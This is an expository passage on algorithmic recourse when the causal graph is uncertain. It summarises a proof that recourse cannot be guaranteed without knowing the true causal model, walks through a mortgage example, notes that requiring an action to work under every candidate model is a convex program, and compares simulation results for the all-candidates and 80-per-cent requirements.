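*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations. Data alone often cannot show which of two features affects the other. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom two explanations fit the data equally well: savings reduce debt, or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each explanation fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both explanations.

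For a two-class linear model with additive interventions or a fixed set S, a convex program can require the action to work under every candidate causal model, because each candidate adds one linear inequality in the same δ. However, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of links of unknown direction. Requiring the action to work under most candidates instead of all is not a convex constraint.

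Li and colleagues tested both requirements in simulations with 20 features linked in a chain and 20 candidate models, using a gradient search over uncertain causal equations. When an action had to work under every candidate, the search found actions for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions succeeded under the true model. When an action had to work under at least 80 per cent of the candidates, the search found actions for 436 people, but only 184 succeeded. The looser rule lets an action fail under up to four of the 20 candidates, and the true model may be among those four.
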